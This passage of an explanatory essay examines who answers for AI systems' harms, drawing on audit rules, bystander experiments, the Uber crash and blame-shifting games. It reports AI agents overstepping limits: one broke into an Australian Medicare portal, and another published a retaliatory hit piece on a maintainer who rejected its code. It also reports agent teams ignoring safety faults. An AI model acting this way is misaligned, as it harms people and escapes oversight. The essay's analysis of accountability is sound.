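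latter could point to the rules as proof of good management, and so felt less pressure to dismiss anyone. The raw counts give little support to the 26% figure, since the rate at those companies barely changed, and the 45% figure rests on a "before" group of six. Other research, including their own work on a broader set of companies, found that the Act made dismissals more likely.

The study's more useful finding is that the Act made no detectable difference to how often companies replaced their chief financial officers, who are much closer to the accounts than chief executives are. If exempt companies had wanted to remove whoever was closest to the error, they should have replaced more chief financial officers too. This suggests that some dismissals were for show. But chief executives at all 84 companies were subject to the signature rule once it took effect, so the study can't show what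 effect signing had.

### Auditors who sign and auditors who are listed

Evidence from audit rules comes closer to isolating the effect of naming a person. An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts, but for a long time the public often saw only the audit firm's name. Britain then began requiring partners to sign audit reports personally. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) found that in the first year of the requirement, fewer companies just reached an earnings target, a possible sign of manipulation, and auditors expressed reservations about more accounts. Audit fees also rose. The results were broadly similar when they compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

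The United States chose a weaker rule. Since January 2017, audit firms have had to name the audit partner in a separate online form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) first found that several measures of quality had improved. But when they compared these companies with others that had already disclosed their partner's name, or whose auditors had reported just before the rule began, eight of nine measures showed no significant effect. The confidence intervals for those eight ruled out large changes, but not small ones.

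The act of signing may explain why the British rule seemed to do more than the American one. A partner who signs an opinion has to think about it at that moment, while the American form can be filed weeks later. But American partners already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than partners elsewhere, so publishing their names may have added little. The two studies can't separate these explanations, and both looked only at the first year.

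### Owners who leave before the failure

Every major British government project has a "senior responsible owner", an official who answers for its success and can be called to give evidence to parliamentary committees. Owners of long projects can leave before anyone knows whether the project worked, whereas an audit partner's name stays on the report after the partner retires. Owners also don't always get enough time for the role. One Home Office appointment letter makes the job full-time, while another tells the owner to do it "alongside your other responsibilities".

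The average time that owners of major defence programmes had served in post rose from 0.5 years in 2015/16 to 2.1 years in 2024/25, according to *Defence: Procurement*, a written parliamentary answer by the minister Luke Pollard (2025). The UK Defence Journal reported an average of 20 months for the owners then in post, when the median programme lasted 77 months.

A typical programme probably has fewer owners than the roughly four suggested by dividing 77 by 20, because the 20 months seem to count only the time current owners had served so far. If they were on average halfway through their terms, a full term would last 40 months and a typical programme would have about two owners. Even then, the official who approved a design would often have moved on before anyone used the equipment.

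The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, concluded that turnover among senior leaders was undermining accountability for major projects, according to Civil Service World. That seems right if accountability means explaining decisions and taking the blame for them, since a successor can't give a predecessor's reasons. But the figures don't show that longer terms produce better projects. Owners may leave because a project is failing, and a longer term doesn't help if the owner is bad.

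AI systems change faster than warships, so the head of recruitment might well still be in the job when an update goes wrong. Legal claims can take longer. Mobley's claim against Workday was still undecided after about three years. A company can prepare for such delays by requiring owners to record their reasons for important decisions when they make them, and to remain available for questions after they move to another post.

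### Bystanders, and people who expect questions

Experiments can separate responsibility from the pay, careers and politics that complicate the evidence so far. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in separate rooms hold a discussion over an intercom. One participant, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

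If listeners decide independently, these results imply that the victim was about equally likely to get help in all three cases. With five listeners who each have a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two listeners at 62% each, it is 86%. The results therefore don't show that a victim is worse off in a crowd, although they are often read that way.

A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others reduces helping, but less so in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. A hidden software fault is more like the voice on the intercom than a street fight, because nobody can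 see whether a colleague is already dealing with it.

Thomas Moriarty tested something closer to naming an owner in 1975. On a New York beach, a researcher left a radio on a blanket and walked away, and an accomplice then stole it. When the researcher had asked a neighbouring sunbather to watch the things, 95% of the sunbathers tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when the two had only exchanged a few words. A simple request made a large difference, at least for a short task with an obvious thief. The owner of a hiring tool, by contrast, has to watch for months for a problem that may never occur.

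In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that expecting to answer for a decision improves people's judgement only under fairly specific conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn before making up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what the audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves mostly look for better ways to defend what they did.

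The head of recruitment reports to a director who wants vacancies filled quickly, so she knows what the director wants to hear. A better audience would be a regulator who has no stake in filling the vacancies and might ask how she tested the tool. The "reasonable steps" standard for bank managers also covers precautions, though we can't tell from Abarca's case whether it improved anyone's judgement.

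### AI teams with a safety lead

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on software in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave programming tasks to single AI agents and to teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

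The researchers gave the agents a treatment goal and a cost goal that they couldn't both meet, to see which one the agents would sacrifice. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of those 28 and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Teams missed a larger share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points on the model with the largest gap and by about one point on the model with the smallest.

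Each coder had one piece of the program, and teams were less likely to test the whole. When coders noticed that the program was missing sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The researchers tried several remedies, including making one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The table shows the gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across five models. For sepsis, safety means the share of cases caught. For the second task, recommending news articles, it means the share of articles that weren't misinformation.

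| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15 | +5 |
| Both | +32 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24 | +12 |

The safety lead therefore more than closed the gap on the sepsis task but had almost no effect on the news task. The sepsis result is an average, and gains ranged from 79 points on one model to none on another. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team helped on the model the researchers examined most closely.

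Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did telling them to report problems to the project manager, who could read the files but couldn't edit them. The safety lead could find a fault and fix it without asking anyone. This fits the idea that an owner needs power but doesn't prove it, because the arrangements also differed in other ways.

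Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random and ran each about 30 times per model, so the experiment is good evidence about these agents on these tasks, but weak evidence about people. An agent told to put safety first will usually try to, and it has no bonus tied to the launch date and no manager who will be annoyed by a delay. Nobody questioned the safety lead afterwards or penalised it for missing something, so the experiment tested task responsibility with powers attached, but not accountability in Bovens's sense. A person who faces a fine might check more carefully than the agent did, or might avoid running a test that could incriminate her.

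### What the positive and null results share

Where naming someone seems to have helped, that person usually had a specific job and was able to do it. The sunbather could see the radio, and the safety lead could run and repair the whole program. British audit partners signed off work they had supervised themselves. The link between code ownership and fewer failures at Microsoft, which may be weaker evidence, also concerns people who did most of the work on the code.

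Where naming an owner made little difference, it often just added a label to an existing arrangement. English patients were already on some doctor's list, and American audit partners already answered to their firms and a regulator. The news task is harder to explain this way, because its safety lead had the same authority as the one for sepsis. But authority to fix a fault is of little use to an owner who doesn't recognise it, and ordinary teams noticed harm in only about 7% of runs on the news task, compared with 27% on sepsis.

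This pattern is easy to see in hindsight, but a handful of very different studies can't establish it. The auditors don't fit it well, because American partners had as much control over their work as British ones. A large employer could test the idea directly by naming an owner for the hiring tool at every site. Half of the owners, chosen at random, would also get notice of updates, two hours a week for checks and permission to switch the tool off. The employer could then plant the same fault in each site's tool, using invented applicants, and count the days until somebody stopped it.

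## When does a named owner take the blame for others?

An owner who gets no notice of updates, has no time for checks and is not allowed to switch a tool off is poorly placed to catch a fault but easy to blame for one. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming the human protects the technology, because people continue to believe that the machine is sound and its nearest operator is at fault.

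### Two accidents and an exception

In March 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. But managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks without shutting the reactor down, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

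Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so whenever the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and was replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

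The operators made real mistakes in both accidents, and Elish doesn't deny it. She objects that these mistakes drew attention away from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain.

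These explanations rest on a few cases that Elish chose, and she studied public perceptions of blame more than legal outcomes. But if the second explanation is right, naming an owner could create a moral crumple zone where there wasn't one. The recruiter in the warehouse case resembles the Therac-25 technicians, since nothing on her screen looked wrong. A head of recruitment who has signed a promise to monitor the tool looks much more like someone who should have stepped in, even if no one gave her the means to do so.

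### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never recognised her as a pedestrian, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. When the car determined that a crash was imminent, Uber's design left emergency braking to Vasquez.

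The full NTSB report describes several decisions that made the crash more likely. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one to run more cars. It had caught 18 operators using their phones in under a year, but managers rarely checked the video from the cars, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. The test division had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had those duties as well as running the tests, a conflict much like the one at the Minerals Management Service.

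The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight and a failure to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez very differently. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a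 judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

At the hearing, which Newsday (2023) covered, the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Authorities said she had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

Vasquez was partly to blame. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber had far more control over the risk than she did. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before impact and missed Herzberg. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, as one did in the Florida Tesla case, but a prosecutor has to decide separately whether to charge each party. In this case, the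 public got a good explanation of Uber's failures, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### Paying someone else to be unfair

People also shift blame in experiments that don't involve crashes. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played a game for real money in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the last two. The first player could also hand the choice to the second, who couldn't refuse it. One of the last two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

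| Who made the unfair choice | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating reduced the first player's punishment by about 70%. Players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when they couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice on average, because enough second players chose the unfair split. When the game ran for ten rounds, the pattern of punishment persisted and delegation became more common.

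In a version where the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, that player lost 2.98 points when the die produced an unfair result, compared with 4.64 for choosing unfairly in person. Delegating to the die therefore shifted some of the blame, but less than delegating to another person did.

This isn't necessarily scapegoating, because the second player was free to be fair and gained from being unfair. Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure that helps to separate scapegoating from deserved blame. It divides responsibility between the players according to how much each one's move raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In their main experiment, 14 of 36 games (39%) ended unfairly, as did 8 of the 20 in which the first player delegated (40%). Delegating therefore raised the probability from about 39% to 40%, and the second player's unfair choice raised it from 40% to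 100%. By this measure the first player was about 2% responsible, but receivers gave that player about a quarter of the punishment.

Now suppose the second player is certain to produce the unfair outcome, for example because they have no fair option. Delegating then raises the probability of that outcome to 100%, and the second player adds nothing further to it. By this measure, a director who gives someone a monitoring job that nobody could do is fully responsible when the monitoring fails.

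People seem to blame an intermediary for making a choice, even a meaningless one. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) had the intermediary choose between two unfair outcomes. The first player still escaped some punishment by delegating, and the intermediary was punished more than when the first player chose directly. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Named owners may therefore attract blame if their signature on a form looks like a choice.

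Having someone else announce a decision doesn't always protect the person who made it. In *Shifting Blame?* (Garofalo and Rott), a spokesperson sometimes announced a split that the decision maker had chosen. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more heavily for an unfair split than when the decision maker announced it. A director who sends the head of recruitment to explain the rejections may therefore make things worse for both of them.

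All these games measure blame through fines for an unequal split of money. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that some players may not consider an unequal split blameworthy. The games are better evidence that people will punish whoever made the last choice than of how much blame they would assign for a death or a lost job.

### Sharing blame with a machine

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars that a human and a machine control together. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as in the Uber crash, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient on faulty automation, and suggested that national rules might work better than leaving standards to the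 courts.

In another laboratory experiment, decision makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the human in that experiment was still supposed to be watching, while these decision makers had handed the decision over. A company that lets an AI system make decisions and appoints someone to watch it could benefit from both effects.

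People may also judge themselves differently when they work with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that employees take more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate is an AI system than when it is a colleague. The researchers tested this by asking 302 people to imagine approving loans with one or the other. Wiles and colleagues found the opposite tendency among some managers, but their experiment compared two labels for an AI rather than an AI with a human. Neither experiment tested how outsiders divide blame among a user, a deployer and a developer, which the warehouse applicants would have to do.

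### How much did the reviewer add?

Companies often answer worries about automation by having a person approve each decision. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, researchers at Tel Aviv University, developed a way to measure how much such a person adds to the outcome beyond what the automation already determines. It uses entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about something. If X is the system's recommendation and Y is the final decision, the simplest version of the human's share is:

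H(Y|X) ÷ H(Y)

The first term is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known, and the second is the uncertainty before anyone sees it. The share is zero if the recommendation always determines the decision, and 100% if the recommendation is unrelated to it.

Suppose a reviewer signs 1,000 loan decisions. The system recommends 500 approvals and 500 refusals, and she overturns one of each. The final decisions are still split evenly, so H(Y) is 1 bit. For any given recommendation, the chance that she overturned it is 1 in 500, so H(Y|X) is about 0.02 bits. Her share of the influence is therefore about 2%, even though she signed every decision. The table shows her share for other numbers of overturned recommendations, also split equally between approvals and refusals.

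| Recommendations overturned, out of 1,000 | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 500 | 100% |

A low share doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless or powerless, since she may have studied every application and agreed with an excellent system. A high share isn't always good either. A reviewer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 100%. The measure also covers only what she did, not what she could have done. If she was free to refuse any recommendation and knew which ones were wrong, she would be responsible under Naumov and Tao's strict test for every bad decision she let through.

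A reviewer's override rate is most useful as a warning. If she has overturned two of an AI system's recommendations in 1,000, her employer could add 20 deliberately bad ones to her queue. If she catches 18, she is probably paying attention and the system is probably good. If she catches none, her employer should find out whether she had the time and information to disagree before treating her signature as a safeguard.

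### Explaining decisions the system made

Some workers answer for decisions they can't change. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each and usually had them demonstrate the AI system they used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management or in jobs where software set their schedules.

The clearest cases were the five people in finance, who had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved their loans. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell them he was sorry. Two branch managers had seen refusals that didn't seem to account for why a customer had gone bankrupt, such as a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance.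 The system gave them little chance to add that context or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and the mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". These workers resemble Elish's operators, but report awkward conversations rather than punishment. They also had to answer to customers about someone else's decision, with no reasons to give. In Kiener's terms, they were expected to answer without having what they needed to do so.

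The doctors, by contrast, made the final decision and expected to answer for it, so they wanted help checking the system, such as a warning when a scan didn't match the data the system had learned from. In the third group, workers could formally disagree, but doing so had a downside for them. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

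Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. Each of the three arrangements came mainly from one line of work, so the differences might have more to do with banking and medicine than with how authority was divided. But the recruiting director's remark reveals a problem that a job description wouldn't, because on paper he was free to disagree.

### Is this an objection only to hollow owners?

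Defenders of named ownership can accept all of this and reply that none of these people was really an owner. The loan officers couldn't refuse a decision, and Vasquez couldn't restore the second operator or turn the Volvo's emergency braking back on. A real owner can refuse a system, stop it and demand information about it. Blaming her is fair if she has those powers and neglects them, as it was with Abarca at TSB. She may even protect the people below her, because without an owner, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest. If Uber had made one senior person responsible for test safety, with no duty to run more cars, that person might have refused to remove the second operator. If she had agreed to it, investigators would have had an obvious person to question about the decision.

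This reply is largely right and gives a good standard for judging an owner after a failure. But it assumes that a company can create a real owner whenever it wants.

Suppose the logistics company has only 30 employees, and its vendor supplies half the employers in the country. When the head of recruitment asks for the results of the latest age test, the vendor sends a brochure instead. It offers every customer the same contract and won't change it for her. Her company has given her all the authority it can, but she still can't make the vendor give her information. She can, however, stop using the tool. Reading 600 CVs at three minutes each would take 30 hours, which is tedious but possible in a week. If her own tests show that the tool marks down older applicants and she keeps using it, she is to blame, however large the vendor is.

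Suppose a small medical practice's records system has acquired an AI feature that ranks patients' messages by urgency. The practice manager is the feature's named owner, but the supplier won't let customers turn it off, and moving to another system would take a year. She can have someone read the messages it ranks last, and she can report any faults she finds. It would be fair to hold her responsible for those tasks, but not for a bad ranking they couldn't have caught. The supplier would have to answer for the rest, and that would probably take a regulator or a law, since the practice can't bargain for it.

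The reply also lets the people who gain most from an owner without real authority design the job. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, players delegated much more often when they could be punished. Nguyen and colleagues cite researchers who argue that some organisations benefit from a lack of accountability and exploit it. An employer's assurance that its named owner is "fully empowered" is therefore weak evidence that the owner has real authority.

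### Signs that the power matches the duty

Outsiders can check for the signs below, which are drawn from the cases in this section and the warehouse example. Nobody seems to have tested how well these signs predict whether blame is fair.

| Power | Evidence that the owner has it | Evidence that she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | She can pay for an outside test without asking anyone | She must ask the manager whose project the test might delay |
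| Stop authority | She has stopped the system, at least in a drill, and it stayed off until she agreed to restart it | She may only "raise concerns" |
| Access to logs | She can look up the model version and settings behind a decision made last month | She has to ask the vendor, which may not reply |
| Rights against the vendor | The contract gives her notice of updates, a way to delay them and a deadline for answers | The vendor can change the model without telling her |
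| Seniority | She can overrule the people who want the system running, and her bonus doesn't depend on it | She reports to one of them |

The authority to stop the system is probably the hardest to replace, because an owner who lacks information can still switch off a system she doesn't understand. It also needs careful wording. After the crash, Uber let any employee in the test division request a suspension of testing for safety reasons. This is a useful way to raise warnings, but someone still needs the power to grant the request. Uber also moved operator training and operational safety into a new department, separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars.

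A court, regulator or board should look at which of these powers the owner had before the failure, since a company can easily grant them afterwards. If she lacked one she needed, it should ask who withheld that power and whether she had requested it. An email in which her director refused her request for access to the logs would be better evidence of who is to blame than the name in the register.

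## Who owns an AI agent that acts across several organisations?

The powers that make someone a real owner, such as stopping a system or reading its logs, usually apply only within her company, but AI agents often act outside it. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions to reach a given goal. Suppose the logistics company replaces its ranking tool with a recruiting agent and tells it to fill the warehouse planner's job. The agent might search a jobs site, pay another firm's service to check qualifications, and start a second agent to collect references. The second agent emails an applicant's current employer, who didn't know the applicant was looking for another job.

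Nobody at the logistics company decided to send that email. Reed and colleagues say the user chooses an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and can change them as it learns more. It can also recruit other AI systems and make payments or other transactions directly. Reed and colleagues think agents are less predictable than employees, for whom companies have always answered, which weakens the case for regulators to treat the two alike. An agent may mistake a correlation for a cause, or accept a risk that its user would refuse, and the user may not find out until it has acted.

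An agent could write several hundred emails within minutes, which makes checking even harder. The email about the applicant also came from a program that was created that day and may be gone by the evening. Nguyen and colleagues call this "recursive diffusion", because each new agent adds another link between the harm and a person.

### An attack from an unknown owner

In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system for AI agents, submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. According to his account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the project required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then searched his past work and published an article accusing him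 of hypocrisy and selfishness. When The Decoder covered the story in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still running and nobody had claimed it.

The operator eventually came forward in an anonymous statement, parts of which Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it went out. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

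Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's instructions included an order not to "stand down" and a description of it as a programming god, but none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity, so he couldn't check the operator's story.

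If the story is true, the operator was careless. Someone who tells an agent to argue with strangers, publish a blog and not ask first can foresee that it may publish something nasty, even without knowing whom it will attack. This is therefore a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. A human probably met the conditions for blame and could have prevented the harm by reading each article before publication, but Shambaugh couldn't find out who that person was.

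Nguyen and colleagues applied their 20 questions to the case and found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability. They used OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis. The supply chain included the makers of OpenClaw, model providers, add-on developers and individual operators. The software's licence disclaimed liability, and the attack appeared too quickly for anyone to step in. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its article instead of his.

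They are especially struck that the agent was the only visible actor and had a human-seeming identity, which OpenClaw's default settings encourage. The missing operator seems more important than the human disguise. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the contribution was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh treated rejecting it as routine. Both recognised the agent as a machine, but that didn't help them identify whom to contact.

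The count of 17 also gives every condition the same weight. Knowing the operator's name would not have made the agent able to feel remorse, but it would have given Shambaugh someone to question or sue. Nguyen and colleagues say the operator was unidentifiable for over a week, while Shambaugh says the operator waited six days to come forward. Either way, the statement was anonymous, so Shambaugh got an explanation but had no one he could hold to it.

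### A known owner and a late explanation

The second case had an obvious owner. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. An agent running on the model was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

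| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |

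OpenAI found the incident while reviewing records of billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay. The size of that review doesn't explain why the company then took at least 29 days to send an email, or why it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, a shorter delay but still a long one when a foreign company's software had broken into a government system.

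OpenAI developed the model and ran the agent, so there was no vendor or customer to share the blame. It apologised publicly on 28 September. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it would "take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop practical approaches to such incidents. This may be useful, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a body that can question the company and judge its answers.

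OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have handled its response better. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that the chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. The government also had to answer, tabling almost 100 pages of correspondence in November after a senator asked for it.

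OpenAI has faced light consequences in Australia so far. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. The delay would have mattered far more if the agent had taken medical records, because patients could have gone 12 weeks without knowing.

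### What Australia proposed

On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and accepted them all, though it kept the full report secret. It plans to legislate in 2027 for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies with the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls during both development and use, and rapidly notify the government of incidents.

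Several recommendations only ask officials to consider an idea, such as mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit. A limit of three days from discovery would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 15 August, at least 26 days before it did. But the rule would have done nothing about the 54 days before that, and a company that rarely checks its agents' records would have less to report. A deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to check those records.

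Another recommendation is that officials explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. This could reduce the problem Reed and colleagues noticed, where a company's careful monitoring produces evidence against it. The protection should probably limit how regulators use the report but leave victims free to claim compensation.

The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit it if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. The test resembles the one for British bank managers, but the offence would apply to the company. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to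 work.

An offence aimed at developers suits the Medicare breach but would fit the matplotlib case badly, because the operator used models from several developers and it isn't clear which model wrote the article.

### From registration to a complaint

A company can link an agent to an owner with four kinds of record. Companies already keep similar records for staff accounts and payments, so none of the four requires new research.

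| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier attached to the agent's actions | Which agent did this | The agent acts without it, or someone copies it |
| Registry that outsiders can search | Which organisation runs the agent | The operator never registers, or gives a false name |
| Human sponsor in the company's identity system | Which employee answers for it inside the company | The sponsor has left or has no authority |
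| Log of delegated authority | Who allowed the agent to do what | Nobody reads it, or it stops at the company's border |

The recruiting agent shows how they could work together. The details are invented.

1. On 1 May the logistics company creates an account for the agent in its identity system, which controls who may use which software. The entry names the head of recruitment as sponsor. It lets the agent read applications and send up to 50 emails a day, and it expires on 31 July.
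2. The company adds the agent's identifier to a public registry, along with the company's name and an address for complaints. The sponsor's name stays private, so angry strangers can't harass her.
3. On 12 May the agent starts a second agent to collect references. The log records that the head of recruitment authorised the first agent, that the first agent authorised the second, and what each was allowed to do.
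4. The second agent emails the applicant's employer. The email carries the identifier and a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient check who sent it.
5. The applicant gets a copy from her boss, looks up the identifier and writes to the company. She doesn't need to know which model or vendor was involved.
6. The company uses the log to find the instruction and passes the complaint to the sponsor, who stops both agents and discovers that nobody had told them to leave current employers alone. She has ten days to explain this to the applicant, who can take the complaint to a regulator if no answer comes.

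The applicant now has an explanation and someone to pursue for compensation, but her boss still knows that she wants to leave. To prevent that, the company would have had to block the agent from emailing applicants' current employers before it started running. The records help prevent harm mainly if the sponsor checks them while the agent is running, or if the company learns from this complaint before its next vacancy.

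### When the sponsor leaves or the agent starts another

Suppose the head of recruitment resigns on 10 May. If the company only closes her email account, the agent keeps running and the complaint goes to an inbox nobody reads. The identity system could make her manager the sponsor, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. It could also suspend the agent until someone accepts the role, which is safer but stops the hiring.

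A compromise would be to give the manager a week to accept the role, during which the agent may read applications but not send emails. If the manager doesn't accept by then, the agent stops. This would be a bad rule for an agent that monitors patients overnight, so a hospital should have a deputy sponsor from the start. Whoever takes over will need the old log to explain what the agent did earlier.

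Agents that start other agents need limits as well as logs. If the recruiting agent starts three agents, each of those starts three more, and so on for four rounds, the head of recruitment is the sponsor of 121 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81), too many to supervise one by one. She could cap the number of agents at ten, give none of them powers that the first one lacks, and make sure stopping the first stops the rest. The agents shouldn't be relied on to monitor each other, because *Aligning AI Teams* reports experiments in which agents in groups ignored problems or left them to others.

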